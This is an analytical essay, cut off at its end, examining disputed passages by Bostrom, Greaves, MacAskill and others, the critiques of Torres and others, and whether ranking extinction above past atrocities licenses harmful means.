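# Disputed passages in longtermist and AI risk writing, and whether they endorse harmful means

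## The passages, the people and the terms of the dispute

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is one of the chief moral priorities of our time. Philosophers at Oxford developed it in the 2000s and 2010s, largely within effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how a person can do the most good. Critics, above all the philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres, quote a small set of passages by longtermists and by writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) as evidence that the outlook would excuse atrocity. Defenders reply that the critics quote these passages out of context, and that ranking one outcome above another does not mean permitting crimes to bring it about.

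In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom listed disasters that have shaped human attitudes to danger, including both world wars, smallpox, the black plague, Chernobyl and AIDS. He wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst of them are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Torres argued in a Current Affairs article, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), that remarks like this trivialise the Holocaust and give longtermists a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise comparable atrocities in the future. Torres had already taken the title of a short book from Bostrom's sentence. A commenter called AlexHT, replying to the forum post that announced the book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*, read the sentence as only a comparison of sizes, in which the smaller things can still be bad. Torres and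 AlexHT disagree about what a person who accepts the comparison has agreed to, and the same disagreement recurs with every other passage in the dispute.

### The terms

The word "longtermism" covers two theses, one much stronger than the other. The moderate thesis, stated at the outset, is essentially the definition in Avital Balwit's *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* (2021). A foundation acts on it when it puts part of its budget into pandemic preparedness for the sake of people born in 2300. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. On that view, when the foundation compares its options, what happens more than a century from now counts for more than everything that happens before. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) uses the unqualified word for the strong thesis, which adds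 to the confusion. In *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to Balwit, Torres accepts the label "longtermist" at one point and rejects it at another, apparently because it has the moderate sense in one place and Bostrom's in the other.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. An asteroid that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe. The influenza of 1918, which killed tens of millions, was a non-existential catastrophe, meaning one from which humanity as a whole can recover. Bostrom arrived at the idea by sorting risks by how many people they threaten (personal, local or global) and how badly (endurable or terminal), and he called those that were both global and terminal "existential". These include what he called "crunches", in which human life goes on but people never develop into "posthumanity", a state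 well beyond the human that would be reached through technology. Torres finds this outrageous because it puts a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve in the same category as a future in which humanity lives well, at roughly today's level of technology, for another 800 million years.

An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 people has an expected value of 100 lives, and so beats the certainty of saving 50. Much of the case for strong longtermism applies this rule to a very large number. Greaves and Tarsney set out the standard argument: nuclear weapons, AI and biotechnology pose a worrying risk of existential catastrophe, society could do a good deal to lower that risk, and the whole future is at stake. They cite 10<sup>16</sup> as a typical lower-end estimate of the expected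 number of future lives, of which about 10<sup>8</sup> fall within the next hundred years. The coming century therefore holds about one part in a hundred million of what an existential catastrophe would destroy. They assume, for simplicity, that maximising expected value is the right way to evaluate a choice under uncertainty, but say that other approaches might not give the same answer.

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, counting lives that could be created. On this view, a world of 20 billion good lives is better than one of 10 billion equally good lives. Torres quotes the ethicist Peter Singer, who said it follows that no more value is lost when an existing person dies than when a child is not conceived, provided the two lives would have been equally long and good. Torres replies by comparing the death of a best friend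 with the case of "Jack", a possible person who is never born, and says the two are entirely different morally. Writers disagree about how much longtermism depends on total utilitarianism. Torres calls the theory an integral component of Bostrom's kind of longtermism. In a forum FAQ, *Response to recent criticisms of EA "longtermist" thinking*, kbog (2020) denies that Bostrom's views rely on utilitarianism but grants that they require some adding up of value across lives.

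A side constraint is a moral limit on what we may do to people, even when crossing it would do more good. The usual example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a sixth person for their organs, but must not. Someone can believe that 20 billion good lives are better than 10 billion and still hold that nobody may kill to reach the larger number.

### Four claims and two diseases

Critics and defenders often talk past each other because a sentence about how bad something is can be cited to support claims that go well beyond how bad it is. An invented case helps separate these claims. A health ministry has £10 million left for the year and two diseases to deal with. If nothing is done, marsh fever will kill 1,000 people and grey lung will kill 50,000.

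"The marsh fever outbreak is less bad than the grey lung outbreak" is a value claim, which philosophers call axiological, because it ranks two outcomes. Hardly anyone would deny it, and a person can say it while grieving.

"The money should go to grey lung first" is a priority claim, and it does not follow from the ranking. Suppose that £10 million would prevent 900 deaths from marsh fever but only 400 from grey lung, because the lung vaccine is expensive and works badly. Then marsh fever should come first, even though it is a much smaller disaster. According to Balwit, longtermist researchers consider not only a problem's importance but also its neglectedness (how much money and labour it already attracts) and its tractability (how easily more work would make progress). Priority claims also vary in how much they would redirect. Greaves and Tarsney think the standard argument may call for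 redirecting less than 2 per cent of world output towards the risks of technology. They distinguish this from an "expansive" longtermism that would still hold if more than half of world output already went to improving the far future, and they think the arguments for that version are much more speculative.

Now suppose the ministry spends everything on grey lung and leaves marsh fever untreated. "The ministry may let the fever deaths happen" is a permission claim, a claim about what someone may do, which philosophers class as a deontic claim. Most people would accept it if the money really had run out. Fewer would if the minister were holding a reserve or had promised the marsh villages a vaccine the year before, though neither fact affects which outbreak is worse.

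Last, the ministry's scientists find they can make a serum against grey lung from the blood of people dying of marsh fever. They propose to infect 200 healthy villagers, who will die, and expect the serum to save thousands. "The ministry may infect them" is also a permission claim, but it concerns inflicting a harm rather than allowing one. The counterpart in the longtermist dispute is the use of harmful means (killing, injuring or coercing people to lower existential risk). Someone can accept all the earlier claims and reject this one without contradiction, and anyone who believes in a side constraint against killing will reject it, however many lives the serum would save.

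Getting from the ranking to the infected villagers requires a further premise, consequentialism, which holds that the right act is always the one with the best outcome. It therefore matters whether longtermists are consequentialists. In her essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary identifies consequentialism as the ethical core of longtermism, and adds that longtermists lean towards it even while they insist that they are uncertain between moral theories. If she is right, the four claims largely reduce to one, because once all of an act's effects have been counted, there is no separate question of whether it is permissible. Greaves and Tarsney, by contrast, say in a footnote that their own theses are about the value of possible actions, do not settle what anyone ought to do or what is morally permissible, and leave room for non-consequentialist considerations.

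That footnote answers only part of Torres's charge. The short book's thesis is that longtermism "could have disastrous consequences if the wrong people" took its central claims seriously, according to a passage that AlexHT quotes in the thread under *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*. A politician could supply the missing premise without Bostrom's help, and a philosopher's disclaimer would not stop him. But the thesis is a prediction about readers, so it needs evidence about who has read these texts and what they did afterwards, which a quotation alone can't provide.

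### The exchange since 2002

Bostrom was in Yale's philosophy department when the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published his paper *Existential risks* in March 2002, according to the Oxford repository's record of the paper. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which he directed until the university closed it in 2024. Two more of his papers are quoted in the dispute. The first, published in *Utilitas* in 2003, made the "astronomical waste" argument that a utilitarian should care far more about whether humanity ever settles space than about how soon. The second, published in *Global Policy* in 2013, argued for making the prevention of existential risk a global priority.

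Nick Beckstead completed his doctoral dissertation on the importance of the far future in the same year. Critics quote a few sentences from its 198 pages that compare saving lives in rich and poor countries. According to Balwit, Beckstead had joined Giving What We Can, an organisation of charitable donors, in 2010, when it focused only on global poverty, and he later sat on its board. He later became a grantmaker, and Torres says he oversaw tens of millions of dollars in funding for Bostrom's institute.

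The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote "The Case for Strong Longtermism", a working paper first circulated in 2019 and revised in 2021. Greaves was the first director of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. MacAskill and Toby Ord helped found effective altruism. Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice* (2020), the best-known introduction to existential risk.

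Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg who shares the worry about extinction, gave an early warning in *Here Be Dragons* (2016). He asked what a political leader who took Bostrom's arithmetic seriously might do, and imagined a nuclear attack on Germany. Torres has cited the example repeatedly.

Torres uses "they" and published as Phil Torres until after the exchanges of 2021. They spent several months as a visiting scholar at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and wrote a paper for the philosophy journal *Inquiry* on the many definitions of "existential risk". In the Aeon essay of October 2021, they call themself a former longtermist who had published a book defending the general idea four years earlier. The podcast Tech Won't Save Us later introduced them as a doctoral candidate at Leibniz University Hannover.

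The dispute was under way by January 2020, when kbog posted the FAQ. On 8 March 2021 Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the Cambridge centre, published a longer reply to Torres's short book, *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. Belfield conceded more than most defenders have, writing that many of the criticisms of Bostrom "strike true" but that newer formulations, especially Ord's, escape them. Whether this defends the disputed passages or gives them up depends on whose view is being criticised. In comments under the book's announcement, Torres had said that the target was "Bostromism", the set of normative claims in Bostrom's work, and that leading longtermists owe a great deal to it.

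The *Current Affairs* article followed in July 2021, and the online magazine Aeon published *Against longtermism* in October. The two articles brought the quotations to a general readership. Balwit published her reply on the Effective Altruism Forum on 13 December. She accused Torres of quoting selectively and added a section on what longtermism cannot justify. In January 2022 Torres answered by reprinting her text with comments between the paragraphs, but stopped before that section, which bears most directly on harmful means. Both writers have a stake in the dispute. Balwit worked at Bostrom's institute, which Torres calls an obvious conflict of interest. Torres also says that three colleagues withdrew from joint projects with Torres under pressure from longtermists. Neither point shows whether a quotation is fair, but readers can check that against the originals.

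MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* brought the view to a mass readership in 2022, and Torres replied in the New Statesman with *Longtermism poses a real threat to humanity*. That November, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had financed longtermist projects, collapsed, and criticism became much more common. In 2023, *Radical Philosophy* published Crary's essay, Current Affairs published *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, an interview with Torres, and Torres published *Human Extinction*, a long history of the subject. Other scholars have also quoted the "ripples" sentence critically, for example in *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the academic book *Calamity Theory*.

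Torres has meanwhile continued to contribute to the field. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) divide its history into three waves. The first was transhumanist and looked forward to remaking the human condition through technology, the second was longtermist, and the most recent is closer to disaster studies and environmental science. In their opening paragraph, they borrow Bostrom's phrase, without objection, to convey how much larger present dangers are than past tragedies. In 2025, Oxford University Press published *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection that includes Greaves and MacAskill's paper. The science writer Adam Becker attacked longtermism the same year in *More Everything Forever*.

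The argument over AI risk writers is more recent and centers on Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. In March 2023 he called in *Time* for a worldwide halt to training the most powerful AI systems. The sentences critics quote against him come from magazine writing and social media, where an author has less room for qualifications than in a journal and readers are more likely to take a sentence as advice.

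## Calling past catastrophes small beside extinction

Bostrom's sentence about ripples comes early in his 2002 paper, where he explains why existential risks are a new kind of problem. Just before it, he sorts risks into types and lists genocide that annihilates a people as an example of a local but terminal risk. He calls a global risk "endurable" if humanity could eventually recover from it, but writes that this is "evidently not to say that it is acceptable or not very serious". He says a conventional world war or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be "extremely horrible", and could be terminal for persecuted groups.

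Bostrom's paragraph is about how people learned to deal with danger by living through a great deal of it. His list includes dangerous animals, poisonous foods and car accidents as well as wars and plagues. Such things happened often, and societies adjusted by trial and error. He then makes the remark about ripples, on the grounds that these disasters have not significantly changed the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species.

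Bostrom wants foresight in place of trial and error because nobody can learn from an extinction after it happens. He doubts that institutions and moral norms developed in response to other dangers will be adequate for this one. He also says that people must be willing to bear "the costs (moral and economic)" of preventive action. That phrase has more to do with harmful means than anything he says about ripples.

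This argument depends only on the premise that humanity survived every disaster on the list, and so learned from none of them how to handle one it would not survive. The added claim about total suffering and happiness is unnecessary to the argument and causes most of the problems.

The other passage comes from an essay by Bostrom (2009). *The Future of Humanity* distinguishes disasters from which humanity could recover from those that would be permanent. Its examples of the recoverable kind are an all-out nuclear war between Russia and the United States, and a pandemic that kills 95 per cent of humanity or more while a few groups survive in quarantine. Bostrom writes that if global civilisation broke down but people could rebuild it, that would be a potentially recoverable setback from the perspective of humanity as a whole, "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". The joke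 inverts Neil Armstrong's words on the moon.

In the next sentence he calls an existential catastrophe different in kind from a "mere" collapse (the quotation marks are his), but adds that in our moral and prudential attitudes "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". In a footnote he asks how much worse extinction would be than an event that killed 99 per cent of people and allowed recovery, and says the answer "requires a theory of value". So he considers extinction worse but does not say in this essay how much worse.

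Torres, in Current Affairs, quotes almost all of the massacre sentence but leaves out the next one, about attitudes, which Balwit restores in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*. The omission matters because Torres draws a conclusion about attitudes, though Bostrom's "perhaps" makes the missing sentence a weaker disclaimer than Balwit's paraphrase suggests. Torres also applies the massacre sentence to climate change, citing the people in the Maldives who will lose their homeland and the 18 million people it may displace in Bangladesh. Bostrom was writing about the fall of global civilisation. He discusses warming in the next part of the essay, where he says that the forecasts may well justify a range of policies to limit it. Torres quotes from that passage, including the admission that warming would be a "huge harm" in absolute terms, but omits the remark about policy.

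The cuts to the ripples sentence are less misleading. Torres's ellipsis removes the words "from the perspective of humankind as a whole", but Torres quotes them in the sentence before. Readers do lose the argument about trial and error and the earlier warning about "endurable". Torres also adds the Holocaust in brackets, though Bostrom's list does not name it. The addition is fair, because the Holocaust was part of World War II and Bostrom named it himself in a similar remark in 2013.

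### Choosing what to divide by

Describing a war as a ripple involves dividing its death toll by some larger number and finding the result tiny. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks*, puts the deaths of the Second World War at 60 million and those of the 1918 influenza at 25 to 50 million. The table divides the war's death toll by three totals. The first two are round estimates, and the last is Greaves and Tarsney's lower-end figure.

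| Compared with | Number of people | 60 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive in 1940 | about 2.3 billion | 2.6 per cent (1 in 38) |
| Everyone ever born | roughly 100 billion | 0.06 per cent (about 1 in 1,700) |
| Possible future lives | 10<sup>16</sup> | 0.0000006 per cent (about 1 in 170 million) |

Nobody would call the death of one person in 38 a ripple. The war looks larger still when its deaths are measured against a smaller population. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million of Europe's roughly nine million Jews, or two in every three. The deaths are the same in every row, but the population they are divided by changes.

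By the measure in the last row, even killing everyone now alive would be a ripple, since about eight billion deaths divided by 10<sup>16</sup> is less than one in a million. Extinction is enormous on this accounting because of the people who would then never be born. A small fraction therefore doesn't show how bad an event is for those who go through it. Calling an event a "ripple" also depends on counting as losses the lives that never begin, as total utilitarianism does. Someone who counts only existing people would compare the war's 60 million deaths with eight billion, which makes the war much smaller than extinction, at a little under one per cent, but not negligible.

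It is unclear which denominator Bostrom had in mind. His 2002 paragraph gives no estimate of future population, and it describes the disasters' effect on total suffering and happiness in the past tense, which suggests the middle row. He brings in future generations only afterwards, as a factor that multiplies the harm by an amount that depends on how much one discounts the future. Torres's gloss in Current Affairs uses much larger numbers from later works, namely Bostrom's 10<sup>58</sup> simulated people and the 10<sup>18</sup> people that Greaves and MacAskill expect on Earth alone. The war's 40 million civilian deaths are one in 25 billion of the smaller number, and Torres offers the image of a grain of sand beside Mount Everest. The calculation is right and reflects where Bostrom's thinking later went, but it does not appear in the 2002 paragraph.

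Other philosophers dispute the very large numbers. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that leading estimates of the value of reducing existential risk leave out population dynamics and background risk, the other dangers that could still end humanity after it had escaped the one in question. Corrections of this kind would reduce the figure in the last row, but they would have to reduce it a hundred-thousandfold to match the row above.

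### Parfit's two wars

The comparison is older than Bostrom. His footnote cites Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), near the end of which Parfit asks readers to consider three outcomes:

1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills everyone.

Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

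With today's population, a war that killed 99 per cent of people would leave about 7.9 billion dead, and a war that killed everyone would kill another 80 million. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the smaller war is 99 times as large as the difference between the smaller war and extinction. But the last 80 million people could have started again, and if the count includes 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the second difference is more than a million times larger than the first. Parfit thought the second difference was larger because the Earth would stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation was only a few thousand years old. He did not think one had to be a utilitarian to agree. A person who cares little about total happiness may still care about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, which extinction would also end.

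In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit retells Parfit's case by describing what follows each war. After the war that kills 99 per cent of people, the survivors grieve, face a back-breaking struggle to rebuild, and perhaps repopulate the world after some thousands of years. After the war that kills everyone, the Earth stays barren. Balwit calls the smaller war a horrific tragedy involving unspeakable suffering, which is consistent with her argument. Parfit's point is about how much worse extinction would be than the smaller war, and a reader can accept it while still believing that the death of 99 per cent of people would be the worst thing that had ever happened.

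### Small by comparison, and small

The relative badness of an event is how bad it is compared with something else, while its absolute badness doesn't depend on the comparison. Suppose a train crash kills 300 people, including a man's daughter. Her death is a third of one per cent of the toll. If the crash had killed 3,000 people, her death would have been a tenth as large a share of the toll, but just as bad.

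Calling the Holocaust small relative to extinction does not imply that it was small in absolute terms, so Torres's charge that longtermists trivialise it does not follow. AlexHT made this point in the thread under *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?*. Balwit makes it with an example about vocabulary, noting that a person who calls one event a genocide and another a murder is not thereby "fine with murders". Bostrom himself says both that past disasters are small beside extinction and that a world war or a ten-year Reich would be extremely horrible. Reading him as saying that the Holocaust did not much matter therefore contradicts what he wrote a page earlier.

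Bostrom's tone is a fault, though one separate from his reasoning. The word "ripple" suggests something pleasant and harmless as well as small. "Tragic … to the people immediately affected" sounds like a passing concession, and it leaves out the bereaved and their children. Balwit's comparison doesn't defend this wording, because people who campaign against genocide don't call murders ripples. Bostrom could have written that humanity recovered from every one of these catastrophes, terrible as they were, without weakening his argument about trial and error. The tone of his pun about the massacre is worse, because the pun is about the deaths of perhaps billions of people. Even Haydn Belfield, a sympathetic reader, thinks the early Bostrom was perhaps too fond of contrarian framing, though he was referring to Bostrom's habit of claiming that the argument works even on very conservative assumptions.

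Very large numbers may be part of the reason some writers call past catastrophes small. Yudkowsky complained that people who would never dream of hurting a child will hear about human extinction and say that perhaps the species doesn't deserve to survive. He thought that deaths far beyond anything in the historical record trigger "a different mode of thinking". Large numbers may also affect how people describe smaller catastrophes, so that a writer used to numbers like 10<sup>16</sup> comes to speak lightly of 10<sup>7</sup> deaths, but this is a guess about psychology that Yudkowsky's remark does not establish.

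Torres later borrowed the phrase. Beard and Torres go on to ask how people who have only ever known ripples can understand, let alone stop, the "tidal waves" that now threaten them, which extends Bostrom's metaphor and repeats his argument about experience. The borrowing doesn't excuse Bostrom's tone in 2002, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the comparison is callous in itself.

The "moral excuse" in the second half of Torres's charge is an excuse for neglecting atrocities, which is a lesser thing than an excuse for committing them. An official in 1994 with good evidence that a massacre was about to begin in Rwanda would have had no reason to ignore it just because it would be small beside human extinction. Extinction wasn't one of the outcomes she was choosing between, so the comparison would have been as irrelevant to her as to the father of the girl on the train.

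If the official has a fixed budget that she can spend either on stopping the massacre or on slightly lowering the risk of extinction, relative size does matter. If she compares the options by expected lives saved and counts 10<sup>16</sup> lives as at stake in extinction, a very small reduction in that risk will outrank stopping the massacre. Balwit says that on the longtermist view the lesser catastrophe matters no less than before, and the greater one just matters more. That is true of how bad the massacre is, but it doesn't help the official decide which to put first. Torres is right to see an excuse for neglect in this case, but the excuse comes from the arithmetic of tiny risk reductions and would be just as strong without Bostrom's word "ripples".

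A defender might add that atrocities have long-run effects, which give a longtermist reason to prevent them. In Current Affairs, Torres anticipates a similar reply about climate change and answers that it wouldn't mean much for longtermists to care about the problem for the wrong reasons. This answer has some merit, since a person who opposed the Holocaust only because of its effect on the course of civilisation would have missed what was wrong with it. But nothing in the 2002 paper limits Bostrom to that reason, and he doesn't mention the far future when he calls a Nazi-style Reich horrible.

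### Did these events leave the total and the future unchanged?

Bostrom's factual claim has two parts, and both are less certain than he makes them sound. The first concerns the total of human suffering. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, so a single war or famine, even a monstrous one, probably accounts for a small part of all the suffering there has ever been. Nobody can be more certain than that, because nobody has measured the total, and a count of deaths leaves out the maimed, the displaced and the bereaved.

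But Bostrom's list mixes single events, such as the First World War, with whole classes of event, such as earthquakes, droughts and smallpox. Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century alone, five times the toll of the Second World War, and had already been killing people for many centuries. Infectious disease accounts for a large part of all human misery. The claim is defensible for Chernobyl and for either world war by itself, but it looks false for several of the other things he names.

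The part about humanity's long-term fate is hard to reconcile with what Bostrom writes within two paragraphs. He names the test explosion of an atomic bomb, which some people at the time feared might ignite the atmosphere, as the first man-made existential risk, and calls the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War a much greater one. The United States built that bomb to win the Second World War, so by his own account one of the "ripples" produced the first weapons with which human beings might destroy themselves. The war also helped to produce the study of such dangers. Beard and Torres trace part of the field's history to Manhattan Project scientists, some of whom founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945.

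Bostrom could reply that he wrote "determined", and that the war changed humanity's prospects without settling them, since the species is still here and its future is still open. This defends the sentence, but if the war's effects are still unfolding, it is too early to call the war a ripple. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker that funds work on global catastrophic risks, faced a similar problem when it compared disasters that kill hundreds of millions with human extinction. It avoided the term "existential risk" for the comparison, partly because whether a disaster counts as one depends on its long-term consequences.

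Bostrom's definition of risk also complicates the case of the war. He holds that a risk existed if people at the time had reason to give the bad outcome some probability, even if it later turned out to be impossible, which is why the atomic test qualifies. He writes in *The Future of Humanity* that a sufficiently horrible global tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would be an existential disaster even if human beings lived on. In 1940, many informed people feared that the Nazis would win and that their rule would last. On Bostrom's account, then, the Second World War may itself have carried some existential risk. The Reich in his 2002 example counts as endurable because he stipulates that it lasts for a decade, but people living under the real one could not know that it would be so short.

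### The objection from the study of genocide

In *Endgame Philosophy*, the humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods find Bostrom callous and say that he defines "existential" too narrowly to be useful. They argue that genocide should count, because those who commit it want to remove some ways of being human from the earth for good, which fits Bostrom's own phrase about permanently curtailing potential. They cite Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories in which totalitarian regimes tested changes in human nature.

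The argument shows that a genocide can be existential in its aims, but not that every genocide is existential in its reach. If the term covered them all, we would need another word for the death of everyone. Schuster and Woods are also unfair to Bostrom when they quote him as classing mass violence as an endurable risk "since humanity could eventually recover", but leave out the first half of the sentence, in which he calls the events extremely horrible.

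Schuster and Woods have a stronger objection to the word "recover". In 2013 Bostrom published a graph of world population with a caption saying that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". This is true of the graph because it shows only total population, so six million births anywhere in the world offset six million murders. The total recovered, although the Jews of Vilnius and Salonika did not. Bostrom has a category for this loss, the local terminal risk, but the loss is not visible on the graph or in a sentence written from the perspective of humankind as a whole. Schuster and Woods draw on the philosopher Theodor Adorno's complaint that "humanity" can become an empty word that hides the differences between the people it covers.

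Schuster and Woods also object to Bostrom's main argument in the 2002 paragraph, that people have no experience of terminal disasters to learn from. They quote the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured much of what others now dread from climate change, including ecosystem collapse, forced relocation and the breaking up of their cultures. Whyte adds that these peoples see themselves as already living after an apocalypse. Extinction leaves no survivors to consult, but these experiences are the closest anyone has to it, and a paper about how humanity might learn to survive could have used them.

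Schuster and Woods think the field hasn't looked. Bostrom complained in 2013 that a search of Scopus, a database of academic papers, turned up 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. They ran a similar search in March 2020 and found 100 on human extinction, 2,103 on dung beetles and 7,166 on genocide. Paper counts are a crude measure of who reads what, and Bostrom's 2002 paper gives better evidence in a brief aside. It mentions genocide as an example of a local terminal risk and adds in brackets that this happened to "several Indian nations". The Ojibwe writer Winona LaDuke, whom Schuster and Woods quote, says more than 2,000 Indigenous nations have gone extinct in the western hemisphere.

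## Weighing tiny reductions in extinction risk against living people

An official who must choose between stopping a massacre and slightly lowering the risk of extinction needs to know how much that reduction is worth. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill have all published answers, and critics quote four of their sentences. Two state how many lives a minute reduction in risk is worth. In a third, Greaves and MacAskill write that one can "simply ignore" what an action does in its first hundred or thousand years. The fourth, and oldest, is Bostrom's remark that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

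### The sums

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) starts from an Earth that stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people on it at any time. That makes 10<sup>18</sup> years of human life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of a hundred years each. He then supposes that existential risk falls by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>-8</sup>. Since 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, the reduction is worth a hundred million lives, which is the figure Bostrom gives.

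Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, do the same calculation with fewer future lives. Their "restricted" estimate is 10<sup>14</sup> lives, or ten billion people a century for a million years. The same reduction in risk is then equivalent to saving 10<sup>14</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup>, or a million, lives. Their main estimate, which allows for settling space and conscious computers, is 10<sup>24</sup> lives, which raises the result to 10<sup>16</sup> lives.

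Bostrom's most quoted figure assumes a future in which most minds run on computers. He estimates that this future could hold 10<sup>54</sup> years of subjective life, or 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right, which leaves 10<sup>50</sup> expected lives. Reducing extinction risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10<sup>-9</sup> × 10<sup>-9</sup> × 10<sup>-2</sup> = 10<sup>-20</sup>) is therefore worth 10<sup>30</sup> lives. Bostrom says that it is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10<sup>20</sup> lives. His inputs give a result ten billion times larger than the one he printed.

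The slip understates his case, so it doesn't weaken his argument. Torres repeats the multiple in Current Affairs and also mistakenly describes the 10<sup>54</sup> life-years as people, which inflates the population a hundredfold.

The probabilities in these sums are illustrations, and are far smaller than the ones Greaves and MacAskill use when they discuss real spending. They guess that AI has at least a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would cut that chance by a hundredth, a reduction of one in 100,000. On the restricted estimate, that reduction is worth a billion lives, whereas $1 billion of bed nets, at about $4,000 per life, would save 250,000 people from malaria.

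Greaves and MacAskill admit that no hard quantitative evidence supports the AI figures. Their examples with better evidence save fewer lives than bed nets on the restricted estimate, which takes the most cautious view of the future. On that estimate, $100 saves 0.02 lives when spent on preparing for pandemics and 0.00003 when spent on finding the remaining large asteroids, compared with 0.025 for bed nets. Their case on that estimate therefore depends on the guess about AI.

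### "Simply ignore"

The sentence about ignoring the first century comes from the version of the paper Greaves and MacAskill circulated in September 2019. They had just defined strong longtermism as the thesis that, in a wide class of decisions, the best option is among the fairly small group with the best effects on the very long run. They concluded that when evaluating actions we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" all effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

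The passage describes a way to draw up a shortlist. Suppose a donor is considering three grants. Grant A would save 2 people now and 1,000 in the far future, grant B would save nobody now and 1,001 later, and grant C would save 25 now and 10 later. If the donor first ignores the people saved now, A and B make the shortlist. The donor then counts those people and chooses A. Adding up everything from the start gives the same answer but takes more work.

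Now add grant D, which would kill 500 people now and save 1,100 later. A donor who ignored the first century would rank D first, although its total of 600 is well below A's 1,002. The shortcut is safe only when the list contains no options like D. Greaves and MacAskill do assume this, but the introduction doesn't mention it. In a parenthesis several pages after the famous sentence, they suppose that none of the options does significant net harm in the short term compared with doing nothing.

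Greaves and MacAskill removed the sentence from the revised paper of June 2021 and do not say why. They also narrowed the thesis from a wide class of decisions to "the most important decision situations facing agents today", and changed their description of society's neglect of the distant future from a "grave moral error" to a "serious mistake". The 2019 version had quoted Bostrom's hundred-million-lives calculation and his remark about saving a billion people with approval, while the 2021 version cited him and gave a more modest calculation of its own.

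Greaves and MacAskill made two other changes that are more relevant to the critics' charge. They now say that their claims are only comparative, and that they do not think the good we can do in the near future is "small in any absolute sense". They also moved the assumption about harm into the argument's main premise, which concerns the far-future benefits available "without net near-future harm".

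They kept the shortlist idea from 2019, however, and worded it more carefully. They write that where the first part of their thesis holds, one can find the near-best options by "focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects".

Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad edited *Essays on Longtermism*, the 2025 collection that includes the paper. Thorstad is also a critic of the numbers. In the same volume, Greaves and Tarsney quote a 2023 text of the paper, and the statement of strong longtermism in that text matches the 2021 version word for word.

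In the popular essay *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) write that the predicted short-run value of our actions "should not weigh heavily" in our decisions, and that short-term effects matter "primarily as mediators of long-term effects". This sounds gentler than "ignore", but it goes further in one respect, because it values short-term effects mainly for what they lead to, whereas a tie-breaker still counts for its own sake, even if only a little.

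Torres quoted the "ignore" sentence in Current Affairs in July 2021, a few weeks after the revision. Torres kept the hedges "in the first instance" and "often", but gave no date for the sentence and also quoted the new version, calling it "a 2021 paper". Readers could not have known that Greaves and MacAskill had already dropped the words. But the two had left them in circulation for almost two years, and sympathetic readers took them seriously. A forum post defending the view, *possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, presents the sentence as an implication of the thesis. The sentence is fair evidence of how Greaves and MacAskill put their view in 2019, but not of how they put it now.

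### "Sacrifice billions"

Torres illustrates the sums in Current Affairs by imagining Greaves and MacAskill in front of two buttons. One would save a million living people. The other would very slightly raise the chance that 10<sup>14</sup> people come to exist. Torres says they would have to flip a coin. This is right for a total utilitarian who maximises expected value, because the two buttons have the same expected value. Torres then writes that in Bostrom's example, which uses a larger figure, "the morally right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions of living human beings".

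"Sacrifice" can mean letting people die, as the ministry did when it left marsh fever untreated, or killing them, as its scientists proposed to do to the villagers. The difference matters even when the same number of people die. A government that spends $1 billion on AI safety instead of bed nets fails, on Greaves and MacAskill's figures, to save about 250,000 people from malaria. Many would call it murder if the government raised that money by seizing nets people were already using and 250,000 people died as a result.

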